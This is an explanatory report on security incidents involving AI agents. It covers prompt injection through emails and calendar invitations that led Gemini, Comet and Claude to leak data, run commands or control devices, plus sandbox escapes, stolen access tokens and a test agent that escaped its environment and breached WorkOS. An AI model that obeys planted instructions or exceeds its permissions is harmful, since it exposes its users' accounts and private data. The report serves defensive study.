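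Retiring the service closed one way out of the containers. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another, which Check Point had found in the spring. It led from the same kind of container straight to the public internet, and a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files through it. In October, a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described a covert channel that used the login limits of a shared package manager as signals.

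The October talk suggests that read-only credentials would have only partly stopped containers from passing information to each other. They would have prevented containers from writing labels, which was the simplest way to pass on a whole email. But two containers can also communicate, more slowly, through anything that one can change and the other can observe, such as whether a service is refusing logins. To prevent this, a platform has to give each account its own copy of the service or hide each account's activity from the others.

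OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Check Point's report. Dots have separate computers, which is a good start, but the ChatGPT containers were separate too. How well Dots are isolated also depends on the services their computers share.

### ShadowLeak and instructions sent by email

A year earlier, an attacker could plant the instruction without persuading the victim to open anything. Researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email to a person who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and the user's documents to write reports. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions by collecting private information from other emails and sending it to the researchers' server.

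Radware named the attack ShadowLeak and called it "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything, according to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*. The victim still had to let the agent read the inbox, but that is ordinary use for an agent that handles email, so ShadowLeak required less from its victims than the later attack did.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not acknowledge the problem publicly until 3 September, though Insurance Journal (2025) links that date to the fix. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

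ShadowLeak and the Check Point attack exploited the same weakness in the model but got the data out in different ways. The Deep Research agent could open web pages, so it could send information to an outside server. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, which made it harder to hide stolen data in a link. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around that restriction using addresses the attacker prepared in advance.

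These repairs all blocked routes for getting data out, and the researchers kept finding others. Blocking them is still worthwhile because OpenAI has said that prompt injection itself is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". But an attacker can still get data out if OpenAI misses a single route.

### A shared link that took over the account

The attack that Parameter Labs published in October 2026 did not depend on the model. ChatGPT can build a small interactive web page, such as a calculator, and show it inside the chat. OpenAI calls this an HTML preview. The code in a preview may come from a stranger, so ChatGPT displays it in a sandboxed frame, which is supposed to keep the code away from the rest of the page and the user's account.

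*How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) summarises how Parameter Labs escaped the frame. The ChatGPT page included a third-party maths component with its own on-screen keyboard. The keyboard accepted messages from any frame on the page, including a preview, and inserted their contents into the main page without checking them. A preview could therefore add a new frame with no sandbox.

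OpenAI's second defence was a short list of websites allowed to supply scripts to the page. YouTube was on the list, and an attacker could make one of its services send back a script of their choice. The script then ran as part of ChatGPT's page, with the rights of whoever was signed in.

An attacker could put all of this behind a ChatGPT share link. If another signed-in user opened it, the script could copy their private data or act on their behalf. The victim did not have to send a message, as in Check Point's attack. Checking the address would have helped little, because the link did lead to ChatGPT.

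Approval settings might not have helped. ChatGPT normally asks for approval on the page, which the script controlled, so the script might have been able to give the approval itself. Willison does not say that Parameter Labs tried this. The same problem arose on ServiceNow, where the agent asked the impostor to confirm their own request.

OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid Parameter Labs $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for something so serious. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported another flaw involving HTML previews, since fixed, that bypassed Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

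On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron combined two critical flaws to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to do it.

### A phishing link that led to a malicious agent

An attacker could also have created a new ChatGPT agent instead of taking over an existing session. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported on 24 July that a single phishing link could have been enough to hijack OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents and create malicious ones.

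A malicious agent could be more reliable for an attacker than a hijacked one. Its standing instructions would come from the attacker, so it would not need a hidden sentence that might fail to override the owner's request. It could also keep working after the victim closes the phishing page, if the builder let it run on a schedule or in response to new messages.

The harm would have depended largely on whether the new agent could use accounts the traveller had already connected. If it could, one click might have given it access to her work calendar and Slack messages. If each new agent needed approval for each account, the attacker would have had to trick her a second time, on a screen that listed the permissions. Her colleagues might also have trusted the agent because it appeared to come from her.

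The owner would have had a better chance of finding this kind of attack than a hidden search in a single reply, because a new agent should appear in the company's list of agents. However, an employee who has built a dozen agents may not notice another.

### What the attacks could have done to calendars and messages

The faults were in different parts of ChatGPT, so a fix for one would not have prevented the others. The last row of the table is an inference, because the demonstration that reached a linked service used Gmail.

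| | Check Point's channel | Parameter Labs' link | Workspace Agent Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Isolation between accounts, together with prompt injection | The web page | The creation of agents |
| What the victim did | Pasted a prompt, opened a shared conversation or used a custom GPT, then sent a message | Visited a share link while signed in | Followed a phishing link |
| What acted for the attacker | The victim's ChatGPT session | A script in the victim's browser | A new agent |
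| Likely reach into calendars and messages | Whatever the session could read; changes and outgoing messages if the approval settings allowed them | Probably whatever the user could ask ChatGPT to do | Whatever accounts the new agent could use |

ChatGPT has been able to connect to Google Calendar since August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* reports that once a user authorizes the connection, ChatGPT can look up events without the user choosing the calendar each time. Check Point's hidden task could therefore probably have copied the traveller's appointments the way it copied email. ChatGPT's Google Calendar permission also covers editing, so a hidden task might have moved or deleted a meeting if her settings let ChatGPT do that without asking. She would have been more likely to notice a missing meeting than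 to notice that her appointments had been copied.

An attacker who read her email could also have tampered with her flight booking, even if she had never connected an airline account. Confirmation emails usually contain a booking reference, and many airlines let anyone with the reference and the passenger's surname change or cancel a booking. The attacker could have used those details on the airline's website, where ChatGPT's approval settings and OpenAI's fix would have had no effect.

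Parameter Labs' script could probably also have sent instructions to other agents. By October some subscribers had Dots, which their owners can instruct in ChatGPT. A script acting as the owner might have told the Dot to message her colleagues or watch her inbox for a particular sender. The script would have stopped when she closed the page, but the Dot could have continued the task until she found it in the Dot's profile and cancelled it.

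## Stolen tokens: the Drift breach and the intrusions of 2026

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had to make an agent do something. Someone who steals the agent's access tokens can use the linked services directly. Researchers staged most of the earlier attacks as tests, but in August 2025 criminals stole tokens from Drift and used them against real companies.

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer and sales records, and some had also connected employees' Google mailboxes. Drift held the tokens for all these accounts.

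### How the thieves reached Drift's tokens

The thieves started in Salesloft's GitHub account, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Between March and June 2025 they downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. They also explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' linked accounts.

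CyberScoop reported that in September Salesloft had still not explained how the thieves got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were stored where they were. Code repositories often contain forgotten passwords and keys, which could connect the two break-ins, but that is a guess.

Salesloft said that a weakness in Drift had not caused the thefts, according to SecurityWeek. That may be true of the chat software, but customers who connected Salesforce to Drift were relying on everything that protected the tokens, including a GitHub account they knew nothing about.

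*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, dates the earliest known use of the tokens to 8 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, so the thieves could use them for at least 12 days. Salesloft disclosed the GitHub break-in in September, about half a year after it began.

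### What the thieves did with them

The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. In Google's examples, they counted the records, listed active users with their email addresses and phone numbers, and then copied support cases. Afterwards they searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves' main purpose was to collect such credentials. A customer who once put a password in a support request might therefore have given them a way into another system.

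On 9 August the thieves also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same company. Google's report doesn't mention calendars, but meeting invitations and flight confirmations arrive by email, so a mailbox can reveal much of what a calendar would.

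When Google first published its report on 26 August, it did not know about the mailboxes and relayed Salesloft's assurance that customers who had not connected Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later it advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The number that lost data is probably between the two, since some companies may have kept quiet and the thieves may never have used the tokens of others.

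Thieves used the same method again in June 2026. They stole tokens from Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors, and used them to read customer support records that LastPass, a password manager company, kept in Salesforce, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach*. The thieves did not reach LastPass customers' password vaults.

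### Why the agent and a new password may not help

The attackers sent requests to Salesforce using Drift's tokens, and Salesforce accepted them. Drift's AI model was not involved, so neither its safety training nor an approval prompt could have stopped the attack. Drift could have kept greeting website visitors normally throughout.

An administrator could have found traces of the theft in Salesforce's logs, which survived even though the thieves deleted their query jobs. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and one of the thieves' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". But to notice these traces, the administrator would have had to look closely at an app the company had approved. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, argues that investigators tend to concentrate on human logins, although approved apps can export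 data in bulk as part of their normal work.

People who suspect a break-in usually change their password. Wes compares this to closing the door while "leaving a reusable contractor badge active". An app with a token does not need to log in, so a new password does not by itself remove its access.

The effect of a password change on stolen tokens differs between services. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), a sponsored article by an executive at a security company, is too sweeping in its claim that stolen tokens survive password resets and do not expire. Google cancels an app's refresh token after a password change if the token covers Gmail, but not if it covers only the calendar. In Microsoft's Entra, a login system for companies, a password change is one of five events that can end a session almost immediately, according to Everywan. The traveller could therefore change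 her password, see one app disconnect, and wrongly assume that she had shut the thief out of everything.

Revoking the token at the service that issued it is the more reliable remedy. This is easy for one person with one app, but much harder for a platform with thousands of customers.

### Composio's attempt to cancel everything

Composio supplies connectors to companies that build agents, so it holds tokens for many people who have never heard of it. On 21 May 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had broken in. According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by an AI model, until one gave access to an internal agent tool.

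Composio used that tool to watch for broken connectors. The attacker used it to get into the systems that repair connectors automatically, added malicious tools, and eventually ran their own code in the sandbox where Composio carries out agents' actions.

The stolen connections made up about 0.3% of those in use. They included 5,001 for GitHub and 12 for Gmail, but only one each for Slack and Google Calendar. Composio confirmed the theft but, while it was still investigating, would not say what data the attacker had seen in customers' accounts.

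It did confirm that the attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into other systems. Some of Composio's secondary systems let people log in with a magic link, an emailed link that works without a password, and the attacker could use these links because he or she could read the employees' mail. A token for one mailbox can therefore give a thief access to accounts that nobody connected to an agent. If the traveller's airline offered magic links, a thief with her Gmail token could probably log in to her airline account.

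The breach also affected Composio's customers. Hyperagent, an agent product, learned that a small number of its own customers' GitHub tokens were affected, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Mintlify, which makes documentation software, learned only that the attacker might have accessed credentials used by its Slack agent. It replaced the credentials and found no sign of a compromise.

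Composio then tried to cancel every token that the attacker might have copied. It revoked tokens for around 100 services and asked more than 50 outside companies to flag or cancel credentials. It could not cancel most of the fixed API keys that people had given it, so it told its customers to ask their users to replace those keys. A person who had connected an account through an agent might have depended on both Composio and its customer to pass on the warning.

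Composio could not revoke a small share of the connections (under 5%). Google, for example, refuses a revocation request if a company's administrator approved the app for the whole organisation, so the token stays valid. The administrator has to remove the app in Google's settings.

Disconnecting an account may not work either. Composio warned that deleting a connection on its platform does not guarantee that the token stops working at the linked service. It advised, "Rotate, don't just delete", which means replacing the key and cancelling the old one. After an owner disconnects her calendar, it might disappear from her list of apps while a thief can still open it with a copy of the token.

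Composio also deleted all Composio API keys created before the night of 22 May. It gave about a day's notice, and products whose developers had not installed a new key stopped working. Cancelling all credentials protects owners but cuts off their agents, which may explain why a platform would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

### Claude sessions stolen from people's computers

A thief can also steal access from the owner's computer. In late August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that someone was using common malware to steal their login sessions. When a person logs in to Claude, the browser saves a cookie as proof, so they don't have to log in again on every visit. A thief who copies the cookie appears to be logged in already and does not face another multi-factor check, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* explains.

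Anthropic wrote that the thief used the sessions to "consume their usage", meaning the amount of work that a subscription allows. Owners could have noticed their limits refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. According to the notice quoted by Malwarebytes, Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions and removed the payment cards from the accounts. SOCRadar reported that one recipient, who posted the warning on Reddit, said the attempt to misuse the account had failed.

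Anthropic found no link between the malware and Claude. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told users that a computer they used with Claude was probably infected, perhaps for some time. Notebookcheck reported that the malware Anthropic named included Atomic Stealer, which criminals had also spread through OpenClaw's skill marketplace. Signing out ends the stolen session, but malware still on the computer can copy the next one, so the owner has to clean the computer before logging in again.

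The thief might also have been able to reach people's calendars. Claude can use Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar once an owner has connected them, so a thief inside the session could presumably have asked Claude to search them. This would have been agent hijacking rather than token theft.

An employer could have had particular trouble noticing the misuse if an employee had connected a work calendar to a personal Claude account, because the company's administrators would not have managed that account or seen its history. Anthropic reported that the thief drained usage. The connectors would also have made it possible to reach email and appointments in linked accounts, but Anthropic did not report that the thief did so.

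The same malware often steals Google login tokens too, which a thief could try using to open the victim's calendar without going through Claude. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, which someone released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August. The data contained 561 login tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not yet expired, and 9,829 for Google, of which 9,213 had not expired. The Google tokens came from 4,144 of the computers.

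### Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS

In the autumn, attackers broke into a series of companies whose platforms developers use to build and run AI products. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a report from Wiz, lists at least nine that disclosed incidents in October. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Wiz had added twenty more related incidents by 23 November. Many of the attackers used AI agents, often built with ARTEX, a free program for automating break-ins. Several unrelated groups use ARTEX, so the incidents could have different culprits.

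Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS disclosed intrusions between 30 October and 2 November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers the three together, but the intrusions differ in who carried them out and what was taken.

| | Northflank | Trigger.dev | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does for agents | Hosts the programs and databases they run on | Runs developers' agents and other background tasks | Handles logins and connections to outside accounts |
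| What the intruder reached | Customers' environment variables, possibly all of them | Environment variables of some customers | Sales and customer support records |
| Confirmed use of customers' other accounts | Strangers used some customers' AI keys | None reported | None |
| What else might have followed | Use of any other service whose key a customer had stored | Use of any service whose key a customer had stored | Convincing phishing messages |

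Developers often keep keys and passwords in environment variables so that a program can read them when it starts. For a travel assistant, these might include the key to an AI model, the key to a reservation system and the password to a database of users' calendar tokens. Someone who copied the variables could reach the users' accounts without going through the assistant.

Northflank told customers to "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted" and replace every key, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reported that the warning covered both secrets attached to single programs and those a customer shared across several. Customers had already noticed strangers using their AI keys. At the start of November, Northflank had not disclosed how the attackers got in, how many customers they affected,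 or whether they had stolen or used other kinds of credentials.

Trigger.dev disclosed less. Its brief statement, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), confirms that an attacker gained access to the variables of "a subset of organizations" and that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the account owners. It does not mention any later use of the stolen values.

The intruder at WorkOS got into an internal tool that its sales staff used. The tool was open to the internet and accepted an easily guessed credential that developers had intended only for testing. In its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS reported no evidence that anyone had accessed its production services or its customers' application data. This could have been the most serious of these cases, because other companies rely on WorkOS to log people in and to connect agents to their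 accounts.

The stolen records included excerpts from WorkOS's Slack conversations with customers. The excerpts came from WorkOS's own sales and support systems, so they are not evidence that the intruder entered any customer's Slack workspace. A criminal could still have used them to write a believable message about a real support case.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the attack to an AI agent that escaped from its test environment while a security researcher was testing it with ARTEX. The researcher came forward after reading about the incident, and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said the data had not gone to anyone else and no longer existed.

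The agent first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the agent had finished copying records in bulk. A criminal would also have had five days before WorkOS noticed.

### Keys to AI models and keys to everything else

Larger thefts took place at other platforms. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway, which hosts developers' programs. The attacker obtained and decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Railway's engineers discovered the attacker six and a half hours after the first exploit.

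Airbyte, which copies data between companies' online services, resembles Drift more closely because its customers give it credentials for those services. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Tricot (2026) reports that an attacker accessed some of these credentials on 16 and 17 November. Airbyte took its cloud service offline to contain the attack and later replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have fewer permissions.

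The thieves in the October attacks looked mainly for keys to AI models. Read and McCarthy explain that a thief can quickly turn such a key into money because brokers resell access to models. Bot Mutiny reported that in two cases Wiz investigated, thieves used stolen company keys to make about 2.5 million requests to models on Amazon's cloud, at a cost of roughly $100,000. These keys do not give access to the owner's agent, so a thief cannot use them to reach a calendar or an inbox.

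There is less evidence that the October thieves used other kinds of stolen keys. Read and McCarthy mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored at Railway, but the allegation comes from social media. They describe no case in which a thief went on to read someone's calendar or change a booking. The thieves may have had no interest in doing so, or nobody may have noticed, since a copied calendar is harder to spot than a large bill.

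The owners of stolen keys had little time to respond. In the two cases Wiz traced, the thief tested the keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. At Northflank, which Wiz did not link to those cases, the instruction to replace all keys came more than two hours after the first alert. In one of the traced cases, heavy use did not begin until four days after the test, so an owner who replaced the key on the first day would have avoided nearly all the cost. But a thief with a token for a mailbox or calendar could copy years of appointments in half an hour.

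## Calendar invitations that gave an agent new instructions

A stranger who knows someone's email address can often add an event to that person's calendar without the token or login needed to read it. An agent that reads the calendar also reads the stranger's text. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such events to redirect agents made by Google, Perplexity and Anthropic.

A calendar is also a target in itself, because it shows where its owner will be and whom she will meet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security got Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Another extension in the same browser could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks by faking the user's click. The calendar was only a target in that attack, whereas an attacker who sends an invitation uses the calendar to give the agent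 instructions.

### How a stranger's event gets onto the calendar

Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, expect most people to keep the default setting. Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some people from choosing it. The option would also not block invitations from a colleague or a former partner.

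Criminals already send invitations in bulk to trick people. Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that Check Point counted a few thousand of these emails a month in April 2026 and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Many lead to a fake Microsoft login page. Email and calendars use different protocols, so a security filter may quarantine the email while the event stays on the calendar.

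These invitations targeted people, but an invitation containing instructions for an agent could arrive the same way. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents.

### The 2025 attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested Google's Gemini assistant in early 2025 on the web, in its phone app and in Google Assistant. Gemini's main model planned each task and called specialised agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. To guard against some of the danger, Google let only the main model start other agents and kept each agent's working text private. But the agents still had to return their results to the main model, and the calendar agent's results included event titles.

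A typical attack had four stages:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The owner asked Gemini about her upcoming events, and the calendar agent passed the titles to the main model.
3. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the owner typed something ordinary, such as "thanks".
4. When she did, Gemini carried out the attacker's request with another tool.

The delay got around Google's restriction. The calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent itself, but the main model could in its next reply, when the attacker's text was already in the conversation.

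*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, notes that the instructions could take effect again whenever the user asked about the calendar, though this was not guaranteed. The attacker had no way to send new instructions, unlike in Check Point's attack on ChatGPT.

The mildest attacks changed only what Gemini told the user, making it read out abuse or recommend investing in a Kickstarter project. Others deleted a random calendar event or added a false one. The instructions also made Gemini open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights through Google Home. On Android phones, Gemini could launch other apps, so the researchers got it to start a Zoom video stream of the user and to open a web address containing the titles of six meetings.

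The researchers used only their own accounts and homes. They list 14 outcomes but did not demonstrate all of them in this study. They relied on an earlier demonstration for false information saved in Gemini's long-term memory, and they described a self-spreading email attack as a possible extension of their work.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk standard from the car industry. They rated each outcome's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation an attacker needs, how often the chance to attack arises, and how much the victim has to do. They then repeated the ratings, assuming Google had added a set of defences they proposed.

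| Outcome | Impact | Risk when tested | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or adding a calendar event | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Switching on the lights or boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Finding the user's location | Moderate | High | Low |
| Copying details of meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Copying emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Opening the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
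| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium |

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, although the ratings they list come to ten out of 14, or 71%. They rated almost all the attacks "very likely" because an attacker needed only a laptop, some computing skill and an email address. This rating measures how easy an attack was, not how often attacks happened, so it does not mean that a typical Gemini user was likely to suffer one.

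The lower ratings in the last column depend on a narrow margin. With the defences in place, the six scores average 1.17, and an average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If any score had been one point higher, for example because an attacker needed less time to prepare, the last four outcomes in the table would have gone back up to high.

The low rating for a deleted event is also debatable. The researchers call the impact minor because the user can easily put the meeting back, but she first has to notice that it's gone. If the traveller learned about Thursday's meeting only from her agent, she might not find out until the client called to ask where she was.

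### Google's repairs and the attacks that followed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them in August. By then Google had extended Gemini's confirmation prompts to more kinds of sensitive action, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and added a classifier, a separate model that checks for malicious instructions. Google reran the original prompts with many variations and said the defences held. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

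In January 2026 the security company Miggo described a new attack on Gemini that also began with an invitation. Gemini told the user that a time slot was free, but it also created a new event with a summary of the user's private meetings in the description, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read that summary. Google confirmed the flaw and took steps against it.

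Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Miggo got past Gemini's defences with instructions in ordinary language. Owners ask for meeting summaries and new events every day, so a filter has little basis for telling the attack from a normal request. Stricter handling of links would not have helped, because the stolen information left through a calendar event. View-only access to the calendar would have prevented Gemini from creating that event.

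A month later, the browser security company LayerX used a calendar event to run code on a computer through Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to programs on the user's machine. These extensions run with the user's full rights and no sandbox, according to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. In the test, the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event listed steps for downloading and running a program, and Claude followed them using an extension that could run commands.

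LayerX had not disguised the instructions. Claude seems to have treated a vague request as permission to follow any instructions in the calendar. A person might have thought the same request meant resolving a clash between two meetings.

### An accepted meeting in Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent. The agent can click, fill in forms and open pages in the browser where the user is logged in to her accounts. On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, its name for a group of attacks on browsers with built-in agents. Two of the attacks started with a calendar invitation in Comet.

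The invitation in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* looked like one for a job interview, with names, an agenda and a time. Text meant for the agent appeared below a gap that few people would scroll past. It claimed that the usual button for accepting did not work and directed Comet to a web page instead. The text imitated a button and the internal reminders that Comet gave its model, which made it look less like text from an outsider.

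The user then asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet opened the attacker's page in the background. The page contained further instructions, partly in Hebrew to get past the safeguards, that presented the remaining steps as a treasure hunt. Comet looked through the folders on the user's computer and opened a file of dummy passwords. It then sent the contents to the researchers' server by putting them into a web address and visiting it.

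Zenity Labs calls this "intent collision", meaning the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. Accepting a meeting doesn't normally involve opening files, but the invitation presented opening them as a necessary step.

In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after sending the data, and in the version that ran in the background it gave no warning. The attack took less than a minute. Zenity's summary, also called *PerplexedBrowser*, adds that many of the agent's actions would look legitimate in a company's logs.

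The attack required the event to reach the user's calendar, the user to ask Comet to handle the meeting, and the wording to work on the model. An attacker could test the wording on a test account as often as necessary, then send the target one invitation. A model that resists most attempts gives less protection against someone who can test this way. Zenity Labs notes that repeated testing is conspicuous, so Perplexity might have been able to detect it.

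### From the calendar to the password manager

Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password in September 2025 so that Comet could log in to websites more smoothly. Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* report describes an invitation that directed Comet to the user's 1Password vault. Comet opened a saved login, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers. It then told the user it had dealt with the meeting.

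The attack worked only if the user had installed and unlocked 1Password's browser extension. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the vault automatically. A person who unlocked it in the morning could therefore have been exposed for the whole working day.

In another test, Comet changed the 1Password account password and copied the Secret Key, a code required to log in to 1Password on a new device. The attacker could then take over the vault and lock the owner out. Two-factor login would have kept the attacker from logging in, and a company's single sign-on would have prevented the password change, but neither would have stopped Comet from copying individual logins out of the unlocked vault.

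Such a theft could harm the traveller more than the loss of a calendar token. If her airline login was in the vault, the attacker could change her flight on the airline's website without using an agent. Deleting the invitation would not help at that point, and she would have to change every password that Comet might have revealed.

### The fixes in Comet and 1Password

Zenity Labs reported the attack on local files on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and, on 23 January 2026, issued a fix that blocked the agent from opening local files whatever its instructions were. Four days later Zenity Labs got around the block by writing the file's address in another form. Perplexity released a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, describes a second way around the block, adding an extra ending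 to the address. Zenity reported that one to Perplexity too.

The password manager attack led mainly to new settings. 1Password users can now turn off automatic sign-in and have the extension ask before it fills in a password. The request appears in a pop-up that the agent cannot see, so a hijacked agent should not be able to approve it. This is an improvement on the confirmation step in the ServiceNow attack, which the impostor could complete. Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injection, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen sites.

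Zenity Labs thinks the site ban is Perplexity's strongest measure and would have prevented the whole attack on the vault. But when Zenity published its findings, users had to turn on the ban and both 1Password settings themselves. People who have never heard of the attack are unlikely to do that.

### How this differs from breaking into a platform

The weakness in these attacks came from giving one agent permission to use Google Calendar, the browser and 1Password together, because a stranger's text in the least protected service could then affect the best protected one. The attackers didn't break into a server. Google Calendar delivered an invitation as it normally does, the agent read an event that its owner had allowed it to read, and 1Password opened for a browser that the owner had unlocked.

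Calendar privacy settings do not prevent these attacks. They control which people can see an event, but the agent reads the calendar with the owner's access. Miggo's attack bypassed the settings this way, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Narrowing the calendar token's scope would have stopped Gemini from deleting meetings but not from opening the windows, because an agent can read hostile instructions with view-only access and carry them out with its permissions for another service.

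The thief who stole Drift's tokens could use them against hundreds of companies without waiting for anyone to act, but an attacker using invitations has to reach each person separately and wait for them to ask the agent about the calendar. Still, Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking another person takes only another invitation. The criminals in Check Point's count were sending hundreds of thousands of invitations.

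The remedies also differ from those for a platform breach, where the operator can cancel the stolen tokens. Replacing tokens doesn't stop an attack through a calendar invitation, because no token was stolen and the agent could use a new one to read the same event again. Someone has to delete the event, and the company that makes the agent has to change what the agent can do after reading an event.

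### A bug, or how models read text

Zenity calls PleaseFix a family of "critical vulnerabilities", but its researchers also write that the attacks exploited no traditional software flaw. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, Stav Cohen, who worked on both the Gemini and the Comet research, argues that the attacker convinces the agent that its user wants what the attacker wants. If he is right, a company can block a particular attack but cannot patch the underlying weakness.

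Google and Perplexity treated the reports as faults to repair, but 1Password decided that its product had no vulnerability and that the risk came from AI browsers in general. It added the new settings anyway. OpenAI, which makes a similar browser, expects training, automated searches for attacks and other safeguards to reduce the danger but not remove it, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw that LayerX found, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that a victim would have to install the tools intentionally and let them run without prompts. Those conditions limit who was at risk, and LayerX's Roy Paz assigned the maximum severity score of 10 himself. But a user who trusts Claude to run commands without asking may not realise that anyone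 who can send an invitation can suggest the commands. LayerX argues that calendar text should never reach a tool that can run commands unless the user has agreed to it at least once.

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury dismisses training and statistical filters as "an imaginary boundary" and prefers technical limits that make an action impossible, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it benefits from this view. Google's experience partly supports it, since Miggo found a new wording that got past the repairs within months. Zenity has also demonstrated attacks on the browser agents of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the problem is probably not one company's mistake.

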